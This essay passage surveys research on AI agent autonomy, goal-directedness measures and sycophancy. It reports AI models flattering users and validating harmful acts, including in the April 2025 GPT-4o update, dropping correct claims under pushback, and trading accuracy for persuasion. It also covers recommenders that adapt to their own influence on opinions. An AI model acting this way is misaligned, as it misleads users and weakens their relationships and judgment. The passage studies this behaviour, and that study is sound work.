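Anthropic used records from Claude Code to measure how long the agent works before it stops. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that, among the longest runs, this time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that existing models could do more by themselves than people let them.

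According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, these runs are at the 99.9th percentile, or about one in a thousand, and the rise occurred between October 2025 and January 2026. The newsletter Latent Space reports that the median run lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed.

Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to the jc-aiwiki summary, the use of automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking each time, rises from 20 percent among new users to over 40 percent among experienced ones. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, reports that experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. They stop checking every step and intervene when something looks wrong, so an agent that asks less often may still be supervised.

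An agent's running time and its capability are different measures. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that one model could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic, in a passage quoted by the website Ftrain, warns against comparing this figure with its own. METR's figure measures how hard a task is for a person, under ideal conditions and with no user to interrupt, and the model may finish the task much faster.

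Later figures from OpenAI show people delegating larger pieces of work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10 percent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. In November, OpenAI said its agents could complete, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's (2026) *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

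Spending data suggest that people still start most of the work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) looked at business customers of Ramp, which issues corporate cards. If agents worked around the clock, AI use should be spread more evenly over the week than other business activity. Instead, Sunday's share of AI use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. This is good evidence against "software factories" that run all weekend, but weaker evidence against agents like C, which would also be quiet on Sundays because few colleagues write then.

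### Goals as a way of predicting

Behaviour is goal-directed if it is best explained by an outcome it tends to bring about, and if it would change when other actions served that outcome better. The best-known account of the first condition is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance.

Suppose someone wants to predict when C will answer a supplier. She could take the physical stance and trace the electrical states of the computer, or take the design stance and read the program to work out what its parts are for. She could also take the intentional stance, which means assuming that C is trying to keep the inbox free of overdue messages and asking what a sensible system with that aim would do. The intentional stance is much the quickest method, and for a complicated system it may be the only practical one. On Dennett's account, its success at prediction justifies talking about C's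 goals, without anyone first having to find a desire inside the machine.

Almost anything can seem to have a goal. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) imagine a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. "The rock aims to stop the water" predicts the rock's effect perfectly, but it is a silly explanation, because the rock would do nothing to stop the water if the pipe were wider.

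### Would it act differently?

Kenton and colleagues give a testable definition of an agent as a system that would change its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise.

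If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, the probability is 0.30. The experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, and lets it learn this over many trials. Heading left now gives the mouse a 0.70 chance of getting the cheese. A mouse that is pursuing the cheese will switch to heading left, but one that merely has a habit of turning right will keep doing so.

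The same method can distinguish a goal from a means. The experimenter cuts the link between where the mouse stands and whether it gets cheese, then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

The system has to have a chance to find out about the change. People can be told, but most programs can't. Many game-playing programs, for example, learn by trial and error and then stop learning. If the rules changed, the finished program would go on making the same moves, so it generally fails the test. The program together with its training process passes, because training under the new rules would have produced different moves. Kenton and colleagues accept this odd result and think that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

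The conclusion also depends on which variables the investigator includes. If she leaves out the cheese and records only the mouse's position, the position will look like the goal.

### A score in bits

The counterfactual test gives a yes or no for each possible influence. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) apply Dennett's idea almost literally to get a quantity. They measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does.

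They first choose a candidate goal, such as getting cheese. They then build a family of imaginary goal-seekers at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect. Each one is as random as it can be for its level of success, so that it brings in no other assumptions. They pick the member that best predicts the real system and compare its predictions with random guessing. For a single decision, the score is

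MEG = max over q of E[log q(D | S) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". D is the decision, S is the situation, n is the number of options, and q(D | S) is the probability that an imaginary goal-seeker would make that decision in that situation. E is the average over what the real system does. If there are several decisions, their terms are added together.

If a system picks the goal-serving one of two options 90 percent of the time, the best-fitting goal-seeker does too. With base-2 logarithms, that goal-seeker's average prediction score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1), or about −0.47, compared with −1 for a coin flip. The goal therefore improves the prediction by about 0.53 bits. The improvement is 1 bit for a system that always picks the goal-serving option and 0 for one that does so half the time. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which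 give 0.37 for the same 90 percent system and a maximum of 0.69. In their example, a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, or 0.28 bits.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 90 percent of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. The score is always zero for an outcome the system can't affect.

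The measure was tested on a small simulated grid with a cliff, a target and gusts of wind. The score fell when the program's moves were made more random. It also fell when the target was enlarged, since reaching a big target is weaker evidence that the program was trying to reach it. The score therefore depends on the task as well as on the system.

The MEG score also depends heavily on the choice of outcome. Any program that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly "goal-directed" towards doing that, so it would be pointless to score a language model on the text it produces. And if the investigator never thinks of the real goal, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence for goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of such evidence doesn't prove a system has no goals.

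Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its run is consistent with all three. They also add a second mouse. If each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. The same problem arises in an office, because C and the colleagues adjust to each other.

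Their argument rules out reading a score as a measure of how much of a goal a machine has. But someone who wants to know whether C will chase late repliers only needs to know which description predicts C's behaviour well and still does when circumstances change, which experiments can show.

### Tests on language models

A weak result can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

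goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose random stacking gives a tower 15 centimeters high, and a model that could build one of 18 centimeters builds one of 17. The model scores two thirds because it added two of the three centimeters it could have added. A clumsy model scores 1 if it builds the tallest tower it can.

The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with up to five simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring function that gave slightly wrong answers. The model could take any number of measurements and average them. The researchers also tested separately how well it could measure.

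Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Most models were not fully goal-directed, and their ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance slightly, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

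These were models from early 2025, tested without the harness that keeps an agent working, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The method will stay useful for longer than the scores. But as Everitt and colleagues point out, it tests only whether a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model whose training rewarded short answers may stop measuring because it is pursuing brevity.

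In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the internals as well as the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. They had it navigate to a target square on 300 grids, ten times on each. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to quirks of the layout.

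The researchers then added a locked door, and the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. A system pursuing only the target would ignore the key. The model seems to have combined real pursuit of the goal with a habit of going after keys.

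Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the target. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. Rajcic and Søgaard had earlier trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the raw numbers inside each network which task it had learned. Their method did no better than chance. The two results are compatible, because a map of one grid during one run is much easier to find than a general signature of having a goal.

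### The thermostat, the recommender and the office

An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It acts all day without instructions, but its maker fixed both steps, so it is automatic. It would get a perfect MEG score for keeping the temperature steady, but it fails the counterfactual test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler.

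Hugging Face calls smart thermostats "proactive" agents because they learn a household's habits. A thermostat that started heating earlier because it detected that the room was warming more slowly would pass the counterfactual test for that change, but it might still fail with the cooler. Whether a system passes therefore depends on the change, and the more changes it can adjust to, the stronger the case that it is pursuing a goal.

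A video recommendation system can pursue engagement, meaning clicks or viewing time, without ever exchanging a word with anyone. If viewers start to skip long videos, the company's next round of training will lead the system to recommend shorter ones. As with the thermostat, a version that has stopped learning would not adapt, so the training is part of the goal-directed system.

It is harder to tell whether such a recommendation system also aims to change its viewers' opinions. Critics worry that it may push people towards extreme opinions because people who hold them click more predictably. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for clicks predicted from a model of the viewer's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues show that this may not work. If the company built its model of viewers from past clicks, the data already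 reflect how people changed after seeing recommendations. If viewers had responded differently, the predictions would be different, and therefore the recommendations would be too. The system is then adapting to its own influence on opinions, which makes that influence goal-directed even though nobody told the system to change anyone's mind.

In the office example, assistant A would keep underlining misspellings such as "recieve" in red even if this made people spell worse. It therefore has no goal by the counterfactual test, although its makers do.

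If the employee adds that this client takes apologies as a sign of weakness, B will probably leave the apology out. Like a person and unlike a thermostat, B can be told what effect its words are likely to have and change them accordingly. Within a single draft, B may be as goal-directed as C.

C's behaviour over a longer period can reveal its goal. Suppose fast replies start to bring in more mail because colleagues treat C's employee as the quickest person to ask. If C is trying to keep the inbox clear, it should slow down, but if it only has a habit of answering promptly, it will answer faster and faster while the inbox fills up. These two versions of C would look the same in an ordinary week but have opposite effects on the office's reply rule.

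B and C therefore differ mainly in autonomy. B pursues an aim for a few seconds at someone's request, while C decides when to pursue it and can continue for months.

### Whose goal it is

C can have the goal of keeping the inbox clear even though the employee set it, because none of these behavioral tests depends on where a goal came from. A courier who wants to deliver a parcel by noon has that goal even though the customer set it, and he will take another street if the first one is closed. As the dispute over built-in rules showed, having a goal in this sense doesn't mean that anything is at stake for C.

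Borrowed goals can be hard to detect. If one employee wants short replies and another wants warm ones, a researcher who pools the emails may conclude that C has no consistent aim. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction in the measurement, which makes the aim visible as "do what this user asked".

More than one party can set goals for the same system. The developer's training may favor brevity or politeness, the company that sells C may want people to use it more, and the employee wants an empty inbox. These goals conflict most clearly in the recommendation system, which the company has designed to keep a viewer watching when she wants to repair a tap. Colleagues who receive C's emails set none of its goals, though its behavior affects them as much as anyone.

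AI systems sometimes have to choose goals as well as pursue them. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models and a group of people choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most models either settled on one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly poorly, and copies of the same model behaved similarly. This was a laboratory task, but if forty employees use the same assistant without specifying a goal, they may all end up with very similar goals.

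### What a goal adds to persuasion

Experiments on political persuasion come closest to showing what a goal adds to a system's influence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. The study covered 707 issues. The researchers told the models to persuade and measured how much people's agreement with a statement changed. Some participants instead read a short persuasive message written by a model.

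Conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 3 percentage points further than the message did, an advantage of 41 percent. With the later GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52 percent. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

The models wrote the static messages to persuade as well, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a goal. It shows that a goal is more effective when the system can respond to what a person says. Another part of the study comes closer to isolating the goal. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. Choosing actions by their expected effect is goal-directed behaviour in the sense used here. Training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51 percent. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended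 to make their claims less accurate, as one would expect if the system selects for agreement and not for truth.

In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to chatbots whose goal was to argue for one of two leading candidates. The conversations shifted people towards the candidate the chatbot supported, and the shift was larger than political video advertisements typically produce. The person who wrote the chatbot's instructions therefore determined the direction of its influence.

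Both studies paid people to take part in conversations that many would otherwise have avoided or cut short. They also measured private opinions rather than norms. Someone can change her mind about late replies while still believing everyone else in her office disapproves of them.

The chatbots in these experiments had very little autonomy. Like B, they wrote only in reply to the participant. They still shifted participants' opinions, so a system can exert goal-directed influence without being an AI agent in the engineers' sense. A system with more autonomy could also choose whom to approach, when and how often.

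## Adaptability and repeated contact with users

An assistant that decides when and how often to contact people gets many chances to learn from their reactions. Adaptability is a system's ability to change how it responds based on what happened before. Assistant C is somewhat adaptable because it waits longer before contacting the designer again after she writes "no rush on these". A product built on a language model can adapt within a conversation, through notes it keeps between conversations, or when its developer retrains the model on user feedback. Adapting within a conversation takes seconds, while retraining takes months, and different people control these processes.

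*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* counts a system as adaptable only if experience changes the rules by which it responds. An elevator that goes to whichever floor someone calls it from follows the same rule all day, even though its destination changes. If it started waiting on the ground floor in the mornings because most calls came from there, it would have a new rule, at least from its riders' point of view.

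### Within one conversation

If a user asks for shorter answers, the model usually keeps them short for the rest of the conversation. It can do this because the request is still in the text it receives for later replies; the model itself hasn't changed. Within a single conversation, the user has most of the control, although the developer can add standing instructions that the user doesn't see.

Users can also talk a model out of a correct answer. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on how agents behave, gives the example of a student asking a model for advice on what to study. The model says a certain university doesn't offer a subject, and the student insists it does. The model should give way only if the student is right, but the survey reports that models often fail to defend correct statements when someone disputes them.

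Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that language models are not adaptable in the sense agency requires. They say a bacterium continually adjusts to its surroundings, while a model depends on data that stopped changing when its training ended and can't learn from what is happening now. They are right that the numbers in the model stay fixed after training. But the comparison is less helpful than it seems, because a bacterium following sugar also relies largely on fixed machinery that responds to changing chemistry.

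Floridi and Sanders also have a more lenient provision, under which an interactive and autonomous system counts as adaptable if it stores its rules as part of its internal state and the observer can see that state. A request for brevity works like a stored rule, so whether it makes the system adaptable depends, as with C's notes, on whether the observer counts the text as part of the system. Either way, the change disappears when the conversation ends unless something saves it.

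### Notes that outlast the conversation

Stored memory lets a system use material from earlier conversations in later ones. The developer decides whether there is a memory and how it works, and the user supplies most of its contents. C has a better claim to meet the criterion than a chatbot that forgets everything, because it wrote a rule in its notes after an experience on Monday and still follows it on Friday. Formosa and colleagues' objection that models can't modify their own behavior is much weaker against such a system, even though its model stays fixed.

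Memory may matter less to users than one would expect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and randomly gave some of them a version that could access their earlier chats. Participants with the memory version rated how much the chatbot remembered at 84 out of 100 on average, compared with 33 for the others. Yet memory didn't make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it had no detectable effect on their mental health or social lives. It did make participants see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend and less of a tool, by 3 points on a 100-point scale.

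People can also feel that a system is getting to know them when it isn't. In the same trial, participants found the warmer versions of the chatbot more personalized even when those versions had no memory. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that people felt increasingly understood by a chatbot over three weeks, although the researchers erased its history after every conversation. Some of a system's apparent adaptation is therefore the user adapting to it.

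These results come from chatbots that remembered at most some previous chats. An assistant that reads a whole mailbox has far more information about its user, and Ibrahim and colleagues expect people to feel understood by such systems with very little effort, whether or not the systems flatter them.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Retraining changes the model's parameters, so it changes the rules of response under almost any description. But the developer does the retraining, users influence it only collectively, and the model has no control over it. The system that adapts is the model combined with the company's training process, just as the game-playing programs pass the test for goals only when combined with their training.

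Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user, can arise from training without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training. The company starts with a model that predicts text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, and reward signals score each response on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. This training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

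Suppose a man writes that he left a friend's birthday dinner without saying goodbye, and asks if that was rude. One response says he was right to look after himself. Another says the friend may be hurt and suggests sending her a message. If 55 out of 100 users prefer the first response, training on their preferences slightly favors it. The friend might have preferred to get the message, but she doesn't rate the responses. The preferred responses to thousands of other questions will have little in common except that many take the user's side, so the model learns to do that.

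The man also gives his rating before he knows how the advice turned out, and first impressions are a poor guide to what people think later. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, chatbots that tried to build a relationship were rated 11 points more engaging than reserved ones on a 100-point scale in the first session. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. A developer who collected ratings only from first conversations would overestimate how much people want a relationship-building chatbot.

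### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update included several changes, among them a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also found that a user's stored memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but found no evidence that memory does so in general.

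OpenAI's standard tests before release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users. User approval, which had helped cause the problem, therefore also helped the update get released.

By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when its metrics are good.

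The episode supports the account of how approval leads to flattery, but it can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once. It also shows how quickly retraining can reach people. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, with one default personality for all of them. Within two days, the update changed how ChatGPT responded to far more people than a flattering colleague could reach.

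### Sycophancy in newer models

Withdrawing one update did not remove the tendency. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Their 2025 preprint of the same title dates the tests to between March and August 2025 and lists GPT-5, a successor to GPT-4o, among the models.

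One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between models and people, because the human figure is zero by design and any second opinion would sometimes differ from the forum's. But Cheng and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they compared the models with paid online raters.

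Another set of statements was about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the act in 47 percent of the answers that took a clear position. Most answers didn't take one, so the overall rate of open approval is much lower, although an answer that simply helps with the plan could also count as a kind of approval.

Kirk and colleagues measured relationship-seeking behavior, such as expressing emotion or claiming personal experiences, in 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The average score rose by almost one point per year on a scale from 1 to 10. This behavior and sycophancy probably both result from training on short-term approval, though a model can be warm without being sycophantic. The measurements stop in 2025, and the models people use in late 2026 may behave better or worse.

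### What agreement does to an apology

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, to see how agreeable answers affect people in a dispute. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the author of one of four Reddit posts that the forum had condemned. They read a reply that either defended or criticized what they had done. Then they rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize, do something to make things better and change something about themselves.

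In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, agreeable vs. critical AI | Willingness to repair, agreeable vs. critical AI |
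|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

A friendly tone did not change these effects, and neither did telling participants that a person had written the reply, although they trusted the reply more when they believed this. Participants also rated the agreeable answers 9 to 15 percent higher, and this preference is why training a model on users' approval teaches it to flatter them. In two of the experiments, participants who received agreeable answers were 13 percent more likely to say they would come back.

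The participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. About 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an agreeable one. Writing a message is closer to real behavior than giving a rating, but participants never sent the messages. The smaller effects in the live chats, where participants discussed their own quarrels, are probably a better guide to ordinary life.

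A serious weakness of the experiments is that they lack a neutral chatbot. They compare agreement with disapproval, so participants may have apologized less because the agreeable AI excused them, or more because the critical AI scolded them. Cheng and colleagues considered using neutral replies but found that people often took them as agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues built a neutral version by adding a second step that stripped validating language from the model's answers. In a study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more than those who talked to a neutral AI, and they weren't worse at seeing the other side. Blaming someone else is different from refusing to apologize, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that part of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the critical replies.

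None of this required an AI agent. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, each participant read one reply that the researchers had prepared in advance, which a printed card could have delivered just as well. Unlike a card, an AI system can produce such a reply for any quarrel at any hour, and it is more likely to do so than most people are.

### Weeks of use

Surveys often find that people who talk to chatbots a lot are lonelier than others. Chatbots may make people lonely, or lonely people may turn to chatbots. In the year before Kirk and colleagues' trial, a third of the participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support, and heavy users of AI were 11 times more likely than others to have done so. Such people differ from the rest in many ways, so a fair test has to randomly assign what each participant uses.

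*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally.

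Participants chose how long to talk, however, and daily use ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which was by far the best predictor of how lonely they were at the end. But that adjustment can't account for changes during the study, such as a break-up in the second week that leads someone to talk to ChatGPT more and also makes them lonelier. The link between heavy use and loneliness could therefore come entirely from other differences between heavy and light users.

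On average, all the groups became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain both changes. The random assignment does show that design affects how much people use a chatbot. Those with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. People with a voice version also seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but only after the researchers adjusted for time spent. Since the voice itself had affected time spent, random assignment no longer fully protects that comparison from bias.

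Kirk and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the system. They found a direction in the internal activity of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship. By adding or subtracting different amounts of it, they made five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Each participant talked to one randomly assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes per session, about either personal matters or British politics. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

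The warmer versions made participants sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship than the colder versions did, each by about 6 points out of 100. Both effects were strongest for a moderately warm chatbot, while the warmest version put some people off. Over four weeks, the chatbot's warmth had no measurable effect on participants' emotional health or social lives. Those who talked about personal matters ended up with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

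The researchers also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. About 23 percent of participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows it for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. Because participants were randomly assigned a version, the chatbot's character, rather than that of its users, caused these differences.

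Ibrahim and colleagues tested sycophancy over time in the same way, randomly assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal topics, many of which involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help somebody. Afterwards, people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real social lives than those in the neutral group, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They had not spent less time with other people. They had also become nearly as willing to take personal problems to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

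The researchers' explanation is that human listeners seem worse in comparison with one that takes no effort to talk to. Participants with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot the gap was only 0.13 points, and its size statistically accounted for about 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction. A separate experiment with 592 people fits this explanation. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and they felt less need to discuss it further.

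These effects are small, and three weeks is a short time in a friendship. But they weren't limited to people who had few friends or thought highly of AI, so it is less likely that only a vulnerable minority is affected.

### Reinforcing norms or changing them

A system that adapts to its user might leave social norms unchanged. If it learns what each person already considers proper and agrees with it, people will stay as considerate or as rude as they were. The political chatbots that argued for a candidate did nearly the opposite, pushing users in a direction somebody else had chosen.

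Several findings fit this reading. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study became more convinced that they had behaved well, which they were already inclined to believe. People also seek out agreement when they have a choice. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easy to talk to, and they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

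But a person's view of a quarrel can conflict with the norm that applies to it. Forum members had judged that the people who wrote those Reddit posts broke a rule of decent behavior, so a model that took a poster's side was supporting the poster's excuse against the norm. Apologies help maintain a norm because they show that the offender still accepts it. If fewer people apologize, the norm may weaken even if nobody has changed their mind about it.

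Suppose the designer in the office takes three days to answer the head of accounts, then asks Assistant B whether she owes an apology. B says that anyone with her workload would have done the same. When the head of accounts asks B whether three days is unacceptable, B says yes. Each is now more certain of being right, and they agree less than before on how soon a colleague should reply. This is conjecture, because all of these experiments questioned only one side of a relationship.

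Other findings are consistent with the idea that AI systems change what people expect. Kirk and colleagues' warmer chatbots moved participants 14 points towards seeing the AI as a friend. After a month, though not after a single conversation, participants were also somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems in general are conscious. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants came to expect conversations with friends to take more effort. On average, participants' views shifted in one direction, whereas they would have diverged if the AI systems had only amplified existing opinions.

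That direction came from the manner researchers had chosen for the systems in advance, and had little to do with the systems learning about individual users. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots retained nothing from earlier conversations, and memory made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial. So the best evidence that repeated contact changes expectations comes from systems that barely adapted to individual users.

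Through retraining, a developer adapts a chatbot to what most users like and then gives everyone the same version. If 55 percent prefer an agreeable chatbot and the company offers only one personality, the other 45 percent get an agreeable chatbot too. This can happen even with a chatbot that only answers when someone writes to it. C's private notes would tend to preserve differences between people, since they let the designer keep answering slowly and the head of accounts keep answering within the hour.

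## Social norms, and whether an AI system can take part in them

Forty people in an office might all answer their email by the end of the next day because each likes to clear the inbox before going home. They would have similar habits but no rule about replies, so an assistant that changed one person's habit probably wouldn't affect anyone else's. A rule that people follow because of one another is easier to disturb, since a change in one person's behavior can affect what the others do.

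### What makes a pattern a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms by what people expect of each other. In *The Rules We Live By*, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough others follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough others expect them to follow it and may be ready to reward or punish them.

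Suppose an employee answers a message by the next day, though she would rather wait, because she has seen her colleagues answer that quickly and believes they would hold a delay against her. If she found out that nobody else kept to the rule, or that nobody minded delays, she would wait. Bicchieri calls such a person a conditional follower. A norm exists if there are enough conditional followers, even if few of them obey it now because they think the others have stopped.

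Habits don't depend on beliefs about what other people do. Bicchieri brushes her teeth every morning and would continue if everyone else stopped. Shared responses to the same surroundings don't depend on such beliefs either. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and would be surprised to see a neighbor without one, but each would wear a coat anyway because it is cold. In her view, moral rules also differ from social norms, because someone who refuses to kill would refuse whatever others did.

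A norm rests on beliefs, so it can exist even where nobody can see anyone obeying it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull wrote that the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers, repaired their roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help they would have to repay. The Ik returned few favors, but a norm of returning favors explains why they worked at night. The beliefs can also be wrong. In an Oregon study in the early 1970s, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they thought only half of other landlords would. An AI system could therefore change a norm by changing what people believe about one another, without changing anyone's own opinion of the rule.

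### Norms and conventions

A convention is a shared way of doing something that each person follows because the others do. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, adopts the philosopher David Lewis's view that conventions solve coordination problems. Strangers can greet each other by bowing, shaking hands or pressing their palms together, and it hardly matters which as long as everyone does the same. A person who bows where others shake hands looks odd, but the others lose almost nothing, so they have little reason to punish her.

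With a social norm, a person can gain at other people's expense by breaking the rule. The reply rule works this way because everyone wants quick answers but nobody wants to stop working to write them. The table applies the numbers from one of Bicchieri's examples, a prisoner's dilemma, to two colleagues, with the employee's payoff first in each cell.

| | Colleague answers promptly | Colleague answers slowly |
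|---|---|---|
| Employee answers promptly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Employee answers slowly | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

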